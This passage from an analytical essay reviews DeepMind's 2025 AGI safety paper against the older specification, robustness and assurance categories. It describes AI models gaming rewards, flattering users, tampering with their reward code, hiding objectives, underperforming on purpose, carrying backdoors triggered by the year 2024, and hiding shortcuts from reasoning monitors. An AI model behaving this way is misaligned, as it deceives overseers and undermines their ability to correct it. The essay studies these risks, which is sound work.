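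"Knowingly" is a strange word for what the loan system does. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of knowledge is very expansive, and say they chose the word for brevity. The test behind the word is useful because, if the reason for a harmful output is inside the system, overseers who could see everything in it and judge it correctly would catch the problem. They would not catch the power-grid agent's mistake this way, because nothing inside the agent would reveal the worn line.

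But the test does not match the principle behind the four areas. Shah and colleagues summarise misalignment as the AI being an adversary, and a biased loan system is not one, because it does not hide its bias or change its behaviour when somebody checks. Testing it on matched applications may be enough to expose the problem, as with an ordinary engineering fault, whereas the coding agent would try to pass its tests.

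One of the paper's examples is also hard to place. Shah and colleagues call it a mistake when an AI system takes a sarcastic post seriously and recommends glue to keep the cheese on a pizza. Yet they list bad training data among the intrinsic reasons, and joke posts seem to be bad training data for a system that learns from them as if they were advice. They could reply that the system couldn't recognise a joke, but that is also a fact about the system. The test works well when the missing information is outside the system, but less well when the system has the information and misunderstands it.

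The confusion is a limited problem in a paper about severe harm, since neither the loan example nor the pizza example would count as severe. It is a bigger problem for the argument that developers can safely set mistakes aside.

### The case for setting mistakes aside

Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of the rest of the paper because a mistake involves no adversary. When a worn transmission line fails, nobody is searching for gaps in the safety procedures as a hacker would, so ordinary safety engineering can largely address the risk. It has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they acknowledge that this is partly because the bar for severe harm is so high. Where people expect adversaries, the defences against them should also stop mistakes.

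For the mistakes that remain, "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" recommends making AI more capable and keeping it out of settings where a few wrong actions could be catastrophic. Developers can also extend a system's use in stages, as they have with self-driving cars, or pass its actions through a "shield" that checks them first, as engineers did with an AI system for cooling data centres.

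Shah held a similar view six years earlier. In the issue of the Alignment Newsletter that discussed Kohli's interview, Shah commented on Vanessa Kosoy's work on traps, which are situations that permanently limit what a learning agent can achieve. Shah thought it "extremely unlikely" that an AI would take an irreversible catastrophic action by accident, and worried much more about an AI that did so on purpose.

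Kosoy replied that most intentional catastrophes can also be seen as cases of ignorance. An agent that hacks its own reward is acting against its designers, but it also doesn't know that the reward has stopped measuring what they wanted. Kosoy proposed an agent that hands decisions to an adviser when it can't tell which action is safe, and argued that this helps in both kinds of case. Under the 2025 test, a hacked reward counts as misalignment because the fault lies in the training. But if one safeguard can address both ignorance and apparent malice, it is harder to distinguish them by the safeguards they need.

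The paper makes two exceptions. The first is original research, where an AI might develop a harmful technology without realising the danger. Shah and colleagues mention mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. An AI might have created such organisms without knowing they were dangerous if scientists had not already warned about them. The second is military use, where competition may push countries to deploy AI despite the stakes.

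The research exception could grow quite large. More capable AI makes fewer mistakes at familiar work, but people will also give it more unfamiliar work, including original research. A shield can only block actions that someone can recognise as dangerous, and staged deployment depends on early failures being small. Neither helps much if the first release of a new organism causes a disaster.

In the military case, the paper's advice to avoid extreme stakes depends on governments showing restraint when they are under pressure not to. Shah and colleagues point out that American and Chinese leaders have affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but armed forces make many other dangerous decisions. The argument for setting mistakes aside is convincing for power grids, where engineers know roughly what can go wrong, but not for AI that does science at the edge of what people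 understand.

### The case for setting structural risks aside

Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks because each needs its own approach, not because they consider them unlikely. These approaches often involve new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't create alone, and people may disagree politically about what would count as a solution. Citing Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), they name the way society is organised, complex interactions and ordinary human tendencies as sources of these risks. Allan Dafoe also co-wrote the 2025 paper.

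The paper's examples of structural risks range from AI companions that distract people from real relationships to surveillance that makes a dictatorship permanent. Some fit the definition poorly. One is the possibility that AI systems are conscious, which raises the question of how people should treat them. That question would arise even with one AI system and one owner. In practice, the area also includes problems that don't belong in the other three.

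The paper's strategy depends on institutions, though a technical paper can reasonably leave those to other people. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that if one developer guards its model and another does not, attackers can use the unguarded one. The Framework's rule on competitors' models could also encourage every company to measure itself against its least careful rival. If standards fell across the industry as a result, the harm would be structural in the paper's sense, because no company could have prevented it by acting differently on its own.

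Shah and colleagues also say that structural risks develop slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. This is hard to reconcile with their assumption that progress may accelerate sharply. New institutions take years to build, and AI cannot speed up elections or treaties as easily as experiments.

### Reactions and replies

Jack Clark, a co-founder of DeepMind's competitor Anthropic, welcomed the paper's frankness in *Import AI 407* (Clark, 2025). He imagined a carmaker reporting that its new trucks go slightly over the speed limit when they think nobody is watching, and that nobody is sure why. He wrote that AI companies were publishing the equivalent, and was puzzled that it did not draw more attention.

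In *On Google's Safety Plan*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised Google for writing down and sharing its plan, and thought this worthwhile however good the plan was. A commenter on the forum copy of the post suspected that a company would ignore or amend such a plan once it interfered with building more capable models, even if the people who wrote it were sincere. The paper doesn't rule this out. Shah and colleagues present it as a research agenda that they expect to change, and it has no equivalent of the Framework's rule that a model at a critical level needs a safety case before release.

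Shah later defended the paper online, in *rohinmshah's shortform*, against the frequent criticism that every AI company's safety plan is to have AI do the alignment research. Shah disputed this for DeepMind and compared using AI to hiring. Managers may hire people more capable than themselves and have to watch for bad hires, Shah argued, but it would be misleading to describe their plan as "hire people and have them do the work". Shah added that the paper mentions AI-driven alignment research mainly among its background assumptions. This understates the research's role a little, because Shah and colleagues also write that human researchers may be obsolete by the time of superintelligence, and that "a key part" of safety will be for already aligned AI systems to align their successors.

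A commenter extended the hiring comparison by imagining that the new employees are ten thousand copies of one person who thinks fifty times faster than everyone else, and that some of them work in the hiring department. One bad choice could then spread through the whole organisation. Shah answered that the chief executive of Google is already in a fairly similar position, and that human employees also flatter and mislead their managers. But Shah agreed that the evidence so far should not reassure anyone much about AI systems scheming against people, because current systems are not capable enough for that evidence to show much.

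Another commenter asked whether DeepMind had any plan for misaligned superintelligence, given that the paper defers "novel risks from superintelligence". Shah recalled that the phrase referred to risks other than misalignment, and thought the paper's defences against misalignment could extend to superintelligence, though with surprises along the way. Shah's personal approach was to forecast capabilities and risks some time ahead, work out how to address them, and repeat. The commenter wanted something closer to the roadmaps for the Apollo Program and the Manhattan Project, which would list the core problems and plausible solutions to try. Shah replied that the paper is a roadmap by that standard, but that hardly anyone outside DeepMind seemed interested in checking whether it was consistent or likely to work.

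The disagreement is largely about continuity. Shah accepts that at some point a method that worked on AI systems too weak to take over must also work on systems strong enough to do so, but expects the step between the two to be much smaller than the distance from Gemini 3 to superintelligence, because DeepMind will keep revising its methods along the way. This approach is sensible if capabilities grow smoothly and people have time to react. But even a small step is hard to test in advance, because a system that intends to take over has a reason to behave well until it can succeed.

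## What became of specification, robustness and assurance

Under the 2018 framing, a system that behaves well only until it can take over would have been mainly an assurance problem, because its operators can't tell it from a safe one. Shah and colleagues treat it as misalignment. Much of the older research likewise appears in their paper under a new heading, grouped with work that the 2018 post kept separate. The matches in this table are approximate, and they are an interpretation that the paper doesn't set out.

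| 2018 category | Where the work appears in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|
| Specification | Specification gaming, a source of misalignment, and amplified oversight, the main remedy for it |
| Robustness | Robust training (misalignment), jailbreak resistance (misuse) and mistakes (set aside) |
| Assurance | Stress tests, interpretability and safety cases |

### Specification: gaming and oversight

Shah and colleagues trace misalignment to two sources, specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. Specification gaming is close to what the 2018 team meant by a specification problem. The reward or training data gives the system an incentive that its designers did not want. The boat-race agent, for example, scored points by stepping back and forth over an arrow. Language models also do this. In one experiment that Shah and colleagues cite, when a user asked a model to comment on an argument and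 mentioned liking or disliking it, the model agreed with the user 80% of the time. One possible cause is that human raters had given higher ratings to answers that matched their own views.

More careful raters would help, but only while people can still understand what they are rating. Amplified oversight uses AI to help people judge AI. It aims for judgments as good as those a person would make if they understood every reason behind an output and had unlimited time to reflect. If a model drafted a contract of several thousand pages, expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it. But if a second model pointed to a flaw in a few lines, a lawyer could quickly judge whether the flaw was real. DeepMind planned to focus on a version called debate, in which two copies of a model criticise each other's answers before a human judge. Debate has a lot in common with the recursive programme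 that Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018.

Debate works only if getting away with a lie is harder than refuting one. A dishonest debater might split a claim into many smaller ones, one of which is false, without either side knowing which. The honest debater then has to guess where the error is and can't show it to the judge. Nobody had solved this problem when the paper came out, and experimental results were mixed. In two early studies with human debaters, debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on a reading test. A later study found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. Training models to debate raised accuracy by about 4%. In these experiments, the debaters' advantage was that they had read a text the judge had not. A superhuman system would probably also reason better than its judge and be more persuasive.

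Another remedy doesn't require anyone to spot the bad behaviour. A coding agent that writes its own tests and is then rewarded for passing them has an incentive to write easy ones. Farquhar and colleagues, whose work the paper cites, stopped rewarding the test-writing step for what happened later and instead had an overseer score it on whether the tests looked useful. Easy tests don't look very useful, so the overseer can score them low without noticing the trick. This prevented the cheating in their experiments, but an agent trained one step at a time may be worse at long-term planning.

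Shah and colleagues also return to the off switch, which they discuss as corrigibility, a system's willingness to cooperate when people correct it. They list corrigibility among the things to train a system to do, which is closer to the gridworlds paper's view of the problem than to the 2018 post's. They do not expect it to appear by default, because a correction may reduce an agent's chances of achieving its current goal.

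### Robustness: one category in three places

Ortega and Maini grouped adversarial inputs, distributional shift and safe exploration in one category. The 2025 scheme separates them because it classifies problems by who, if anyone, causes them.

Adversarial inputs now fall mostly under misuse, as jailbreaks. As with image classifiers, the basic defence is to search for inputs that break the model, train it to behave properly on them, and repeat. Leike's observation that an attack on one network tends to work on others has held up. An automated method found strings of text that broke open models, and the same strings broke closed ones. After a decade and more than 9,000 papers, anyone with full access to an image classifier can still fool it easily. Shah and colleagues therefore accept that complete resistance to jailbreaks may be impossible, and combine training against them with monitoring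 and limits on who gets access.

Distributional shift is now covered mainly under misalignment, as part of robust training. Good oversight of ordinary inputs will probably make a model behave well on average, but the model may still fail badly in rare situations that training never covered. Developers can look for or invent such situations and train on them too. People can't check every case, so a cheaper AI judge scores most of them and refers the ones it is unsure about to human reviewers. A deceptive model could evade this training by misbehaving only after it sees the factors of some enormous number. Developers have no practical way to compute those factors, so they can't put them in a training example. One proposal is to alter the network's internal activity directly, as though it had seen the factors, and train against any misbehavior that follows.

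Ordinary accidents were moved into the category of mistakes. The cleaning robot that pushes a wet mop into a socket while trying out a new technique belongs in this category if nothing in the robot or its training could have indicated the danger. Since the paper sets mistakes aside, safe exploration gets the least attention of the three under the new scheme.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

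Goal misgeneralisation, the other source of misalignment, is the case the 2018 categories handled worst. Rohin Shah, Vikrant Varma and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), with an agent in a simulated 3D world. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, earning reward for each correct visit and losing reward for each wrong one. During training it shared the world with an expert that already knew the order, and it learned to follow the expert.

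The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner just as skilfully and kept losing reward, even though it could observe the losses.

Like the cleaning robot that threw out people's tools, the agent was competent and had a correct reward function, so its case doesn't fit well under either specification or robustness. Ngo had wanted such cases to count as specification problems.

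In their 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues call a specification incorrect when it leads to specification gaming, and underspecified when several goals fit it on the training data but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. An experiment from the 2022 paper fits the second definition, because "visit the spheres in order" and "follow the partner" earned the same reward as long as the partner was an expert. In 2022 that specification was considered correct, and the paper was subtitled "Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals". By 2025 the word "specification" had come to cover the training data as well as the reward, so the same experiment counted as underspecified.

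This is an improvement, because it directs developers to something they can fix. They could add bad partners to the training, so that the two goals would require different behavior. But every finite set of training examples fits more than one goal, so every specification is underspecified in this sense, and developers can't use the label alone to decide which systems to worry about. The obvious fix is also a form of robust training. The paper thus describes the cause as a specification problem and addresses it with robustness methods, so the boundary between the two, which Shah wanted drawn more precisely in 2018, now matters less.

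The two sources can also combine. The paper describes an experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained models in settings that rewarded minor gaming, such as flattering the user. The models then occasionally tampered with the code that calculated their own reward.

### Assurance: stress tests and safety cases

Assurance kept its name, at least in the paper's headings, and its task became more specific. In a stress test, a team takes the argument that a safety method works, picks out an assumption and tries to find a case where it fails. Hubinger and colleagues tested the assumption that standard safety training removes bad behaviour. They trained coding models to insert security flaws only when the prompt gave the year as 2024, then put them through the usual training to be helpful, honest and harmless. The models still inserted the flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

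Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a language model's hidden objective. One team trained the model to exploit known biases in the program that scored it, and not to reveal this. Several other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Most of them found it, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed. The outside auditors whom Shah would like to see at AI companies could fail for the same reason if they had access only to the finished model.

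A stress test that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, as the gridworlds paper had already warned about test suites. Interpretability could in principle provide stronger evidence, because a deceptive model might pass a behavioural test while its internals still reveal the deception. Shah and colleagues consider the field too immature for this, although partial methods already have uses. In one study, people found inputs that made a model fail in 35% less time when the words that most influenced the model were highlighted.

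The results of all this work feed into safety cases. An inability case is an argument that the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. Developers support it with capability tests, much as they do for misuse, since a model too weak at hacking to help a skilled attacker probably can't do much damage alone either. But a misaligned model might underperform on purpose. It could defeat training by trial and error by never trying the actions that would show its ability. Training on expert examples is harder to resist, and it often brought out the hidden skill in experiments with models that hid a skill unless given a password. Even so, the paper warned in 2025 that inability cases might stop applying soon.

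In an incentives case, a developer argues that the training process rewarded the intended goal and nothing dangerous. The weakness of this argument is that a system can be rewarded correctly and still learn the wrong goal, as the agent with the spheres did. The developer would also have to show that training covered the situations the system will meet in use, and nobody knows how to show that.

An understanding case would rest on an analysis of the finished model thorough enough to certify that its outputs are safe without checking every possible input. Kohli wanted verification to do this. Full proofs are feasible only for small networks, so such a case is still only a hope for large models. The paper also describes safeguards meant to prevent a misaligned model from causing severe harm, which support another kind of safety case.

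### A training accident in both vocabularies

In October 2026 Google disclosed an accident that fits both schemes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reported that, in one training run, a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) had accidentally applied to this written reasoning.

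Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, shortcut-related wording in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, which on its own would have made the penalty look effective. But solution features associated with shortcuts rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

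Google compared this with a similar run with the reasoning hidden, in which mentions stayed roughly constant. Two runs provide little evidence of how large the effect would be in a bigger model, but the comparison makes the penalty a likely cause of the drop in mentions. Most shortcuts still appeared in the reasoning at the end, so reading it had become less reliable but was still of some use.

In 2018 terms, this was a specification error that weakened assurance. Google wanted the model to take fewer shortcuts, but the penalty discouraged it from mentioning them. The older vocabulary makes it clear that a fault in one part of a safety effort can damage another. Here, the penalty removed some of the evidence that people would have used to discover the error.

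In the terms Shah and colleagues used in 2025, the cause was a faulty input to training, as distinct from a flaw in the beliefs or goals the model had learned. An investigator using that description would check the training set-up first. The penalty alone could have taught the model to leave shortcuts out, so the investigator need not assume that it meant to deceive anybody. The four risk areas are less useful here because the paper defines misalignment as causing harm, and a small, unreleased experimental run did not obviously harm anyone.

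Eighteen months earlier, Shah and colleagues had recommended in the 2025 paper that developers use different techniques for training and for assurance. When bad behaviour disappears during training against a judge, the model may have stopped it, or may have learned to do it in a way the judge can't detect. Dragan and Popa, who both worked on that paper, cited the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The accident is also a warning about incentives cases, because a developer can be wrong about what its own training rewards.

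Cheng pointed to another gap in assurance. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro before CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control what appears in their written reasoning, existed, so the release lacked a measurement that overseers relying on that reasoning would have wanted. The model later scored higher on the benchmark than any current model, but nothing connects that result to the accident.

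### Who still uses the three terms

DeepMind does not seem to have explained publicly why it stopped organising its work around specification, robustness and assurance. The 2025 paper's reference list has no entry under Ortega, the 2018 post's first author, and its list of earlier surveys of the field omits the post. Victoria Krakovna, who announced the 2018 blog, was a core contributor to the 2025 paper, so a complete change of staff does not explain the omission. The paper also cites Krakovna's collection of specification gaming examples. In the passage Krakovna quoted, the 2018 team offered its categories only as "a useful categorisation for ongoing and future research", so DeepMind could stop using them without having to retract a claim.

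Google still uses the words "specification" and "robustness", but for topics within broader categories. Its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon covers adversarial robustness among its safeguards against misuse, and "specification gaming, cheating and overreach" in a separate chapter on loss of control.

The pattern is similar elsewhere. CSET grouped the whole field under the three terms in briefs from 2021. Çağatan and Zhao still used two of the terms in 2026, but they were rebuilding the gridworlds. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda from a 2025 international conference, has three main parts of its own: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The part on development includes specification, meaning the work of defining what a system should do.
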